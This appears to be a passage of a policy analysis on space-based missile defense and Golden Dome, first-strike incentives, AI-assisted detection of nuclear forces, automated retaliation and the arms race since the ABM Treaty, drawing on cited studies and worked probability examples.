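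Replacements also take time. Rocket Lab launched Puma 16 hours and 42 minutes after receiving the order, beating the previous record of 27 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Mission Goes from Orders to Launch*. But the satellite was ready and the company had already gone on alert, a step that took up to 48 hours, as Space Systems Command's *US Space Force demonstrates responsive launch for VICTUS HAZE mission* (2026) explains. Rocket Lab announced Puma's first completed approach 19 days after launch. A missile attack is over in less than an hour, so only spares already in orbit would help during one. Replacements matter more in a long war. Because low-orbit satellites are short-lived, CBO's interceptor layer would need nearly 1,600 new ones a year, or about 30 a week, even without losses, so its factories would already be running when losses began.

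### The shield as a target and a threat

Golden Dome would depend on its tracking satellites to follow glide vehicles, so those satellites would be an obvious early target. Iran followed the same logic on the ground in 2026 when it struck the radars that guide American interceptors.

Space-based missile interceptors also threaten other countries' satellites, which are easier targets than missiles. A boost-phase interceptor has to hit an accelerating rocket within minutes of an unannounced launch. A satellite moves at a steady 7 to 8 km per second on a predictable path, and the attacker chooses when to strike. An SM-3, a ship-launched missile interceptor, hit a satellite in 2008.

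CBO's constellation would keep about 20 interceptors within reach of any launch site in the latitudes it covers. At least as many would be within reach of any satellite crossing those latitudes at a similar height, and they would not have to arrive within the three to five minutes that missile defense allows. In principle, they could also reach the warning and communications satellites 36,000 km up. Climbing there from low orbit takes a speed change of about 2.4 km per second, less than the 4 km per second that many interceptor designs provide. But the trip would take about five hours, so the interceptor's battery and sensors would have to last much longer than missile defense requires.

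Critics argue that this makes such a shield provocative. China or Russia could not tell from the satellites themselves whether the interceptors were meant to stop missiles or to destroy its own satellites, so it would have reason to prepare for both. The shield is also vulnerable to a local attack. To protect ten missiles from CBO's defense, an attacker would have to destroy only the 20 or so satellites in reach, out of 7,800, plus those that arrive while the missiles are burning. Firing two SM-3-class missiles at each of the first 20 would cost about $1.15 billion, compared with $743 billion for the interceptor layer. The interceptors could shoot back, but any used for self-defense could not be used against missiles. According to The War Zone, protecting the satellites could also raise the cost of Golden Dome.

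The Space Force replies that rivals moved first. General Chance Saltzman, then its top officer, said in February 2026 that "our adversaries have already put interceptors in space" and that the United States wanted to restore the balance for the sake of deterrence. A spokesperson later said he meant anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground or from aircraft, and satellites like SJ-21, which has a grappling arm. The missiles are not based in space, and SJ-21 has to approach its target slowly, so neither resembles thousands of interceptors in orbit. China's test in October supported the claim much more strongly, because Shiyan-33 fired a projectile from orbit.

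That test is still more relevant to provocation than to vulnerability. American interceptors might deter an attack by threatening Chinese satellites in return, but they would not make the tracking satellites harder to hit. A country that relies on its satellites more than its rival does also has more to lose if each attacks the other's satellites.

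## Could better defenses tempt a state to strike first?

Attacking satellites first can open a gap in a rival's missile defenses. Nuclear strategists also worry that a state with such defenses could attack first and rely on them to stop whatever missiles the rival has left.

### What a small shield is worth

Suppose a state has 100 interceptors that each hit 80 percent of the time, and its rival has 400 nuclear warheads on separate missiles. If the rival launches them all, the interceptors destroy 80 and 320 arrive, so the defense makes almost no difference.

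If the shielded state strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the rival's warheads, 40 survive. The shielded state can fire two interceptors at each, so each survivor has a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of getting through, and on average 1.6 arrive. The shield stops about 38 warheads, fewer than the 80 it would stop in a full attack, but those 38 are nearly all the rival has left.

The shield also lowers the level of suspicion at which a first strike would look worthwhile. For a leader who cares only about how many warheads land at home, the expected number is 320 times the chance that the rival attacks if the leader waits, and 1.6 if the leader strikes first. Striking first gives the lower number whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.5 percent. Without the shield, 40 warheads would arrive after a first strike and 400 in a full attack, so the threshold would be 10 percent.

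The rival can do the same calculation. If it launches first, 320 of its warheads arrive, compared with one or two if it waits too long. Each side then has a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war.

An average of 1.6 arriving warheads is still far from safe. The chance that none of the 40 arrives is 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20 percent, and firing the 20 leftover interceptors raises it only to 38 percent. Both figures assume that interceptors miss independently. If there is a 10 percent chance that a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in the tracking software, disables the whole shield and lets all 40 warheads through, the average rises to 5.4.

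Warheads may also survive or be destroyed in large groups. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose half of the rival's 400 warheads are on one submarine, and the attacker is certain to destroy the other half but has only an 80 percent chance of sinking the submarine. On average 40 warheads survive, as before. But one time in five all 200 survive, and the shield can stop only 80 of them. An average of 24 warheads therefore get through, which raises the threshold for striking first back to 7.5 percent.

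Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought about such odds. Most academics hold that a first strike is pointless unless it is nearly certain to destroy everything, because even 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. The "damage limitation" school, which has long shaped US policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. On that view, a shield that lets through only one or two of 40 surviving weapons is valuable. Calculation can't settle this, because how much damage a country would accept is a political judgment.

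There is a little evidence on whether people would act on a temporary advantage. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games in which military officers, officials and academics could exploit a flaw in an opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack, but that figure alone does not show how many would have attacked without it.

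### Finding the missiles before they launch

AI could strengthen a first strike by making interceptors more accurate and by helping to find the rival's weapons before they launch. The table shows how many warheads arrive on average if the defender spreads all 100 interceptors as evenly as possible over the surviving warheads.

| Share of the 400 warheads destroyed on the ground | Survivors | Arrive if interceptors hit 80% of the time | Arrive if they hit 90% of the time |
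|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 320 | 310 |
| 80% | 80 | 12.8 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 40 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 20 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.001 |

If a first strike destroys 80 percent of the enemy's warheads, raising the interceptors' hit rate from 80 to 90 percent halves the number of warheads that get through. Destroying 90 percent on the ground instead of 80 cuts the number that get through to about a thirteenth. Software that locates launchers could therefore increase the temptation to strike first more than software that steers interceptors.

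Israel's strikes on Iranian launchers in 2025 helped its interceptors in the same way, but about a fifth of the launchers survived 12 days of war. In the table, a nuclear first strike with an 80 percent success rate would let about 13 nuclear warheads through, and it would have to reach that rate within minutes.

### Could AI expose a whole arsenal?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI far beyond human ability could produce weapons that end mutual deterrence. The possibilities they mention are a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, the ability to locate every mobile launcher, and a missile defense that removes a rival's ability to strike back. They do not explain how a state would develop them.

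*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives a more detailed account. It lists six things an attacker must do at once: keep the rival from launching on warning, find and sink its submarines, find its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, stop the surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept these out of reach.

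Of the hidden weapons, mobile launchers are the easiest to imagine AI finding. China and Russia carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, and intelligence agencies probably already have many pictures of them, some from parades. Winter-Levy calls finding them a good job for machine learning because satellites collect more images than analysts can look at. Narrowing the area where a launcher could be would also reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs to cover it.

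Even after an attacker locates a launcher, the launcher can move before a missile arrives. If it drives off at 60 km per hour just as the attacker fires from another continent, it could be anywhere within 30 km when the missile lands about 30 minutes later, a circle of about 2,800 square kilometers. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, which shrinks the circle to about 310 square kilometers. Doubling the launcher's speed would make either circle four times as large. Roads and terrain would rule out much of the area, but decoy trucks and netting over roads would make the search harder.

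An attacker could avoid this problem by tracking every launcher until impact. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that a state would rely on this, since it would have to follow all the launchers at once across a large country and keep sending their positions to its weapons.

Submarines are even harder to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far in it, so navies mostly have to listen for quiet vessels in a noisy ocean. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines can be so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help by combining sonar with magnetic sensors, which detect how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and with satellite radar, which might detect faint wakes on the surface.

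Pimpale thinks a large satellite constellation could do much of this. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and laser sensors might spot even a stationary one within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. But Pimpale concedes that only underwater drones could follow a submarine continuously. Winter-Levy objects that such drones have limited endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and Horowitz adds that better batteries and smaller electronics would matter too, along with better AI. The dispute over submarines is therefore largely about how soon someone can build enough long-lasting drones.

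An attacker gains little from tracking most but not all of a rival's submarines. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of tracking each of ten submarines, it would track all ten only about 60 percent of the time. The rival can lower those odds by using decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or by keeping its submarines close to home, as Russia and China generally do.

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy, notes that some command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to help block the order, though an attacker could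 not rehearse one on the real network without risking discovery.

### What each side of the dispute assumes

Pimpale's argument depends on AI making weapons much cheaper for one side only. The forecast is that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million, and the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and a defender who fires two interceptors at each missile would still spend twice as much as the attacker.

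Even a tenfold drop in costs would be hard to achieve by automating desk work. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on sales and administration. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of the drop would have to come from production, which includes materials and technicians. Pimpale reasonably replies that engineering and testing also make many purchased parts expensive. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

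Hendrycks and colleagues instead assume that one state could gain sole possession of superintelligent AI and use it to build decisive weapons before its rivals respond. They also warn that a state that expects to fall behind may attack before any such weapon exists. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Today's equivalent might be sabotage or an attack on a rival's data centers.

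Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive because they assume that rivals can adapt about as fast as the threat grows. Many ways of adapting are cheap and do not require advanced AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also assume that leaders will demand near-certainty before striking first, an assumption nobody can test in advance. There is some historical support for both assumptions. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But it never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike.

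They make an exception for a very fast jump in AI ability, which could open a "window of vulnerability" before rivals respond. The risk would depend partly on how visible the change is. Rivals can see a state launch thousands of satellites or fill the ocean with sensors, and they have years to react, but they might not notice if its software suddenly became much better at analyzing images it already had. Still, Winter-Levy expects military bureaucracies to take much longer to adopt a breakthrough than AI developers take to make it.

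By this reasoning, a disarming strike depends on both a missile shield and the ability to find the rival's weapons. A shield is slow to build and hard to hide, but the ability to find weapons could improve quickly and in secret. A software update could therefore give a state that already had a large shield the ability to disarm its rival.

The RAND researcher Edward Geist is skeptical for another reason. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, he argues that AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe. According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, Geist thinks complete awareness of an enemy's forces is unattainable because hiders can exploit mobility, ambiguity and complex surroundings. AI could also help hiders as a "fog-of-war machine" that produces false signals. A Modern War Institute essay gives examples, such as fake images in a satellite feed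 or underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

Geist's argument depends on AI helping deception at least as much as detection. That is plausible for trucks, since a decoy truck is much cheaper than a launcher, but deception can also add dangers. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that a state that can't trust its information about the enemy may be less willing to strike first, but more inclined to build extra weapons and spy more aggressively.

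### What fear of a shield can do

A missile defense can be dangerous even if it works badly. A rival can count the interceptors and satellites but can't see how good the software is, so a cautious planner will assume it is very good. Suppose the 100 interceptors in the earlier example hit only 40 percent of the time. After a first strike that destroyed 90 percent of the rival's warheads, firing two interceptors at each surviving warhead would still let about 14 through, a catastrophe for the state that struck. But if the rival assumes a hit rate of 95 percent, it expects an average of only 0.1 warheads to get through, and it may decide that waiting is too dangerous.

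The quickest remedy is launch on warning, which means launching missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. In the example, this raises the number that arrive from one or two to 320. It also makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles when there were none. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. If a warning system produced one convincing false alarm a year, and leaders mistook one in 500 such alarms for a real attack, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 20 years would be about 4 percent.

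A state can also spread out its launchers, move them more often, send them fewer radio messages, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Winter-Levy warns that each of these protects the force but makes an accident more likely. Pimpale expects governments to begin making such changes, and planning attacks on each other's satellites and AI industries, as soon as they believe a rival might succeed. An order to launch on warning can take effect almost at once, even though the spending on a shield may take decades.

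Rivals may also misread each other's intentions. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia understands deterrence differently from the West, as constant pressure, in peace and war, through both military and non-military measures. Software built on one side's assumptions could misclassify signals based on the other's. For example, a state might raise the readiness of its interceptors as a precaution, and its rival's software might classify this as preparation for a first strike. The paper is conceptual and contains no evidence about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces.

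Most contributors to *Strategic Stability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review roundtable on nuclear stability and new technologies, including AI, were worried too. In the *Introduction*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe them as "collectively pessimistic in the short to medium term" for three reasons: new weapons can create incentives to strike first, more states are acquiring them, and shorter decision times can distort leaders' judgment. But Trinkunas and Lin also note that drones, cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles have not led to nuclear escalation in Ukraine.

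In the same issue, Horowitz takes a more balanced view and admits that there is almost no direct evidence. He argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate have little reason to let AI make risky decisions, while vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted. If he is right, missile defenses aimed at a small nuclear power put pressure on the kind of state most likely to automate its response.

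Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology at first, then distrust it after failures, and only later judge it accurately. In the first stage, the shield's owner might think it is safer than it is, and the rival might also overestimate the shield. Both errors make a first strike more likely.

### Automated retaliation

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for retaliation, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Accounts of it vary, and it is unclear whether it was ever fully in service. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that, once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

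A system like Perimeter gives a government less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because the government can be sure of retaliating even after its leaders are dead. But Perimeter would not solve the problem that a missile shield creates, because it guarantees the order to launch but doesn't increase the number of missiles left after a first strike. In the example, it would send 40 warheads against 100 interceptors. To overwhelm the shield, an automatic system would have to launch before the first strike landed, relying on warning sensors alone, so a false alarm could start a war.

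North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The Modern War Institute essay cites this as a possible sign of interest in full automation and raises the question of whether Golden Dome could push other states toward automation too. North Korea made the declaration at least two years before Golden Dome, so it probably reflects an older fear of an attack on its leaders.

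Others expect AI to increase the pressure. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suspect that nuclear arsenals could resist even very advanced AI, since the weapons are simple and not connected to networks. But they think a frightened government might still give more people the power to launch, or build a system that fires unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. It could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, where no interceptor could stop the effects on the climate. Their argument requires only that governments believe AI threatens their arsenals, even if it doesn't.

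Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would also make nuclear threats more effective. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Participants then read an explicit nuclear threat. In one version, the Russian military would carry it out in the usual way. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

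The researchers ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in 2023, on about 1,060 more in 2024, and on 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Each member of the public read only one of the two explicit threats, while the members of Parliament read both.

In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by about 12 percentage points and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by 13 points. About 20 percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary one. The second sample read milder wording that did not stress that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

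Members of Parliament reacted less strongly:

| Average answer from members of Parliament | Vague threat | Explicit threat | Explicit automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

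Automation did not make the politicians find the threat significantly more believable or an accident significantly more likely, but it did make them slightly more willing to back down, by 0.18 points on the scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain about what a machine would do, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had given in.

The study therefore gives some evidence that automation could benefit a state that makes nuclear threats, but the effect on actual politicians was small. The scenario did not include a missile shield, and it removed a major doubt by telling participants that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was on. The study is relevant here because a state that automated its forces out of fear might find the system also useful for intimidation and be reluctant to switch it off.

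France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will not give AI control over key nuclear decisions. Russia has been more ambiguous. Horowitz proposes that nuclear states agree to keep a person in charge of every launch, but expects the states least sure of their ability to retaliate to be least willing to sign.

### Can defenses steady a crisis?

Missile defense could also make nuclear war less likely by stopping a small attack or an accidental launch. Lalwani thinks current US defenses would probably stop a lone ICBM. Even at the lowest success rate consistent with the test record of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), four interceptors would stop a single warhead about 86 percent of the time if their failures were independent. Real decoys or a flaw shared by the interceptors could make the odds much worse.

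An accidental launch could involve more than one warhead, however. If GMD fired four interceptors at each warhead, a single Russian Sarmat carrying ten warheads would use 40 of the system's 44 interceptors, and two such missiles would require 80.

A defense can also give leaders time. Without one, a president who hears that three missiles are approaching has less than 30 minutes to decide whether to retaliate before they land. With interceptors that hit 80 percent of the time and four shots at each missile, the chance of stopping all three is 99.5 percent. The president can then wait to see whether the attack is real, whether it was a mistake, and whether anything gets through. Interceptors offer little reason to wait if the warning is of hundreds of missiles.

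AI might add to that time. Horowitz suggests that faster recognition of a launch could give leaders more time to think, and Trinkunas and Lin make a similar point about surveillance from space. A better classifier could also identify a false alarm like the one in 1983. But it would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, and an officer who trusted it completely might not question its warnings as Petrov questioned the Soviet system's.

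Defending missiles makes a first strike less tempting, while defending cities can make it more tempting. Suppose the rival in the earlier example had its own 100 interceptors around its missile silos, and the attacker sent one warhead at each of the 400 silos. The interceptors would stop 80 of those warheads. The other 320 would destroy 288 missiles at the same 90 percent success rate, leaving 112 instead of 40. If the rival launched those 112 in retaliation, 32 would get through the attacker's shield instead of one or two. Jervis distinguished between defending missiles and defending cities, but that distinction is hard to preserve in a national shield that covers both.

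Limiting the size of the shield may be the most practical safeguard. With 20 interceptors instead of 100, the shielded state could still fire four at a lone warhead and stop it more than 99 percent of the time. But if it struck first and its rival retaliated with 40 surviving warheads, it would stop only 16 and 24 would arrive. Better software would hardly change this, because even 20 perfect interceptors would let 20 warheads through. A rival can count interceptors much more easily than it can judge their accuracy, so it has less to fear from a shield that stays small.

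Golden Dome's first stage, meant to stop only limited attacks, comes fairly close to the stabilizing case, but the full defense that the 2025 order called for does not.

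## Do better defenses set off an arms race?

A rival that fears a large missile defense can respond long before any crisis by adding warheads or building weapons that go around it. Critics of missile defense have predicted this since the 1960s. A buildup that follows a defense does not prove them right, because governments build weapons for several reasons and tend to publicly cite the one that sounds most acceptable. Checking whether work on the weapons began before the defense did, and whether it stopped when the defense ended, helps show whether the defense caused the buildup.

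### The race before 1972

The Soviet Union moved first, destroying an intermediate-range missile with an experimental interceptor in a 1961 test. In November 1964 its army paraded the Galosh, a nuclear-armed interceptor meant to protect Moscow. As Baklitskiy, Cameron and Pifer (2021) explain in *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship*, some American intelligence analysts believed that an air defense system near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, could stop missile warheads too. Officials in Washington feared that the Soviets were starting to build a nationwide defense.

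The Pentagon responded with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) describes the planning behind this, in which the Pentagon prepared for a "greater than expected" threat, meaning a Soviet defense better than US intelligence agencies' highest estimate. By the late 1960s, the United States had enough weapons to destroy half the Soviet population and 80 percent of Soviet industry, although the Pentagon had decided that destroying a fifth of the population and half of industry would be enough to deter an attack.

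This is the critics' strongest example, because American officials said at the time that they were reacting to a Soviet defense, and that defense did exist. But MIRVs were also attractive because adding warheads to a missile cost less than building more missiles, and the extra warheads could target the growing number of Soviet silos.

### What the treaty changed

At a 1967 summit, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea that limits on missiles should be tied to limits on defenses, but Soviet leaders accepted it within a few years. On May 26, 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide defenses and allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow, and the Americans put theirs beside a missile field in North Dakota. The American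 site became fully operational in 1975 and closed in February 1976 after Congress declined to keep funding it.

The reasoning was that if neither side could block retaliation, neither would gain by striking first or need extra warheads to get through. The treaty also required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, where they could not guide interceptors. Large radars take years to build and are hard to hide, so a country that broke this rule would give its rival plenty of warning.

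The buildup continued after 1972, so fear of defenses was evidently not the main reason for MIRVs. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries kept replacing single-warhead missiles with MIRVed ones. In 1990 the United States counted 8,210 warheads on its long-range missiles and the Soviet Union 9,416. The treaty may still have prevented a larger buildup, since neither side had to add warheads to overcome a growing defense.

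Britain and France are a better test because their arsenals were small enough for Moscow's 100 interceptors to matter. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a package of decoys and new reentry vehicles for its submarine missiles. In the 1980s France thought it needed roughly the whole load of one missile submarine to saturate Moscow's defenses. After the Cold War, Russia kept those defenses at about the same size, and Britain and France cut their forces while still expecting to get through. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, after earlier planning to cut to 180. Its defense secretary, Ben Wallace, cited Russian investment in missile defense as a reason.

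Baklitskiy and colleagues take this as a sign that neither country will let Russian defenses weaken its deterrent. The end of the Cold War explains much of the reduction, and a minister defending an unpopular increase has reasons to blame Moscow. But Chevaline's only purpose was to defeat a defense, so in this case a defense did cause an offensive program.

### Russia after 2002

In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. Russia objected only mildly. After the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The Russian military had already wanted to keep some of its land-based missiles with MIRVs.

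A race to build more warheads did not follow. Later treaties cut the number deployed, and New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550. Russia was short of money and bound by treaties, so it invested in new kinds of weapons instead. President Vladimir Putin unveiled several on March 1, 2018, presenting them as an answer to American missile defense.

The Avangard glide vehicle grew out of Albatros, a Soviet missile project that began in the late 1980s, partly in response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. That was more than a decade before the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The design also suggests that defenses were the motive. An SS-19 missile can carry six ordinary warheads but reportedly only one Avangard, which would be a poor trade unless Avangard's designers expected interceptors to stop many of the six.

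The Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile whose very long range would let it fly around defenses. The United States began work on a similar weapon, Project Pluto, in 1957, before any working missile defense existed, and canceled it in 1964, largely because ordinary ICBMs could do the job. Russia has ICBMs too, so its decision to pursue such an awkward weapon may reflect doubt that they will always get through. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed underwater drone, avoids missile defenses completely.

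Russia did not need these weapons to get past existing defenses. By 2021 it could deploy more than 1,400 warheads on long-range missiles, while the United States had 44 interceptors. Baklitskiy and colleagues report that Russian planners fear American precision weapons could one day destroy much of their force and better interceptors could then stop the rest. Domestic politics probably also played a part, since Putin gave the 2018 speech less than three weeks before a presidential election and the weapons looked impressive on television.

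### China's buildup

Chinese officials have a stronger reason to worry because they started with fewer weapons. In 2021 China had an estimated 130 warheads on land-based missiles that could reach the continental United States and 48 on submarines. If a first strike destroyed 90 percent of them, about 18 would remain to face 44 interceptors.

That year China tested a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it completes a circuit. It can approach the United States from the south, while American defenses mostly face north. Sankaran counts it among the weapons that Russia and China developed to defeat US missile defense. But the Soviet Union deployed an orbital system in 1969, before the United States had any defense against ICBMs in service. It did so partly to get around American warning radars, so a country can have reason to build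 such a weapon for surprise alone.

China has also built hundreds of new silos in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. The Pentagon estimated that China had a stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020. Its December 2025 report put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The stockpile roughly tripled in four years while the number of American interceptors stayed at 44, so the buildup can't be a response to defenses already in place.

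In *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship among the United States, Russia, and China* (Zhao and Stefanovich 2023), Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, writes that some Chinese experts know today's defenses pose no serious threat, but most expect the United States to acquire far better ones. Many believe only cost and technology have held it back. American skeptics, including Costlow, doubt that this fear is genuine. Others suspect that China wants the status of a great power, or wants its nuclear weapons to do more than deter a nuclear attack. Zhao thinks the fear is genuine, but concedes that Beijing has not explained why gradual American improvements call for hundreds of silos.

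Both accounts could be partly right. A government that wanted a larger arsenal for status or for use in a crisis over Taiwan would find missile defense a convenient justification, and one that was simply afraid would build much the same silos. China's silence about its motives makes them harder to tell apart. China tested a long-range missile over the Pacific in July 2026, its third such test since the 1980s, and *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026) notes continuing uncertainty about why it is expanding its forces.

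### Arms control since February 2026

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if Washington did the same. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, and no talks were under way when the six months ended in August.

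Missile defense was probably not the main obstacle to US-Russia arms control talks. Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's buildup as key factors. Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington, saying it had confirmed it was ready to load stored warheads onto its missiles and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

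On November 19, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, The Korea Times (2026) reported in an article with the same title.

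China and Russia called Golden Dome deeply destabilizing in a joint statement in May 2025. China's more recent complaints concern weapons in space generally. On September 15, 2026, after the United States confirmed that it had weapons in orbit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States to stop its military buildup in space, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026). Six weeks later, China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile.

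That test was probably not purely a response to Golden Dome, though China may call it one. The satellite, Shiyan-33, launched in March 2026, only 14 months after Trump's order, and a weapon like that normally takes years to develop. *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cited the test as the reason the United States needs a Space Force. But the Pentagon already had weapons in orbit by then, so those weapons were not a response to the test either.

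The first stage of Golden Dome is meant to stop "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", General Guetlein said in September, according to the Arms Control Association. A decapitation strike is a surprise attack on a country's leaders. It would most plausibly come from submarines near the coast, which Russia and China have and most smaller states do not. A defense against such a strike should worry Russia and China less than a nationwide shield would, because it protects the ability to retaliate, as a defense of missile silos does, and would stop only a small part of an all-out attack.

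Rivals still have to think about the second stage, due by 2035, because a missile force takes about that long to build. CBO judged that Russia or China could overwhelm even its $1.2 trillion version of the shield with missiles they already have. If that is right, they would build more only to prepare for a more capable shield.

### What software does to the race

Software makes it harder to judge how much of that insurance is enough. The Avangard took about 30 years to go from the first Soviet work to service in 2019, but defenders can update a classifier in months, or perhaps days, once they have data on a new decoy. Attackers can reprogram a missile's maneuvers just as quickly.

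Suppose an attacker introduces a new countermeasure every 24 months, and each one cuts an interceptor's kill probability from 0.85 to 0.6 until the defender adapts. With two shots at each missile, leakage (the share of missiles that get through) rises from 2.25 to 16 percent. A defender who needs 12 months to adapt spends half the time at the lower kill probability, so leakage averages about 9 percent. If AI shortens the adaptation to three months, the average falls to about 4 percent. If the attacker then introduces a new countermeasure every six months, the average returns to about 9 percent.

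In a long war, then, the benefit depends on which side speeds up more. But a nuclear war may involve only one attack. The attacker can keep its best countermeasure secret until then, so the defender's fast updates would come too late.

The more lasting effect may be on how planners judge an opponent's defenses. In the 1960s, American officials assumed the worst about Soviet defenses even though they could photograph the radars and interceptors. The software behind AI-enabled interception can't be photographed, so its capabilities may be even harder to judge.

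Even without AI, interceptor hardware has already improved beyond the limits officials described. Sankaran quotes Greg Thielmann, a former State Department official, who recalled that American officials once ridiculed Russian worries that the SM-3 could intercept ICBMs. The newest SM-3 did so in the 2020 test. Sankaran calls this "technological creep", in which engineers and program managers keep improving a system without senior officials weighing how rivals will react. Routine software updates make such creep even easier, since nobody has to approve a new missile.

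The number of interceptors limits the harm this uncertainty can do, because an ordinary interceptor can stop at most one warhead. A rival that wants ten warheads to get past 100 interceptors never needs more than 110, however good the software is.

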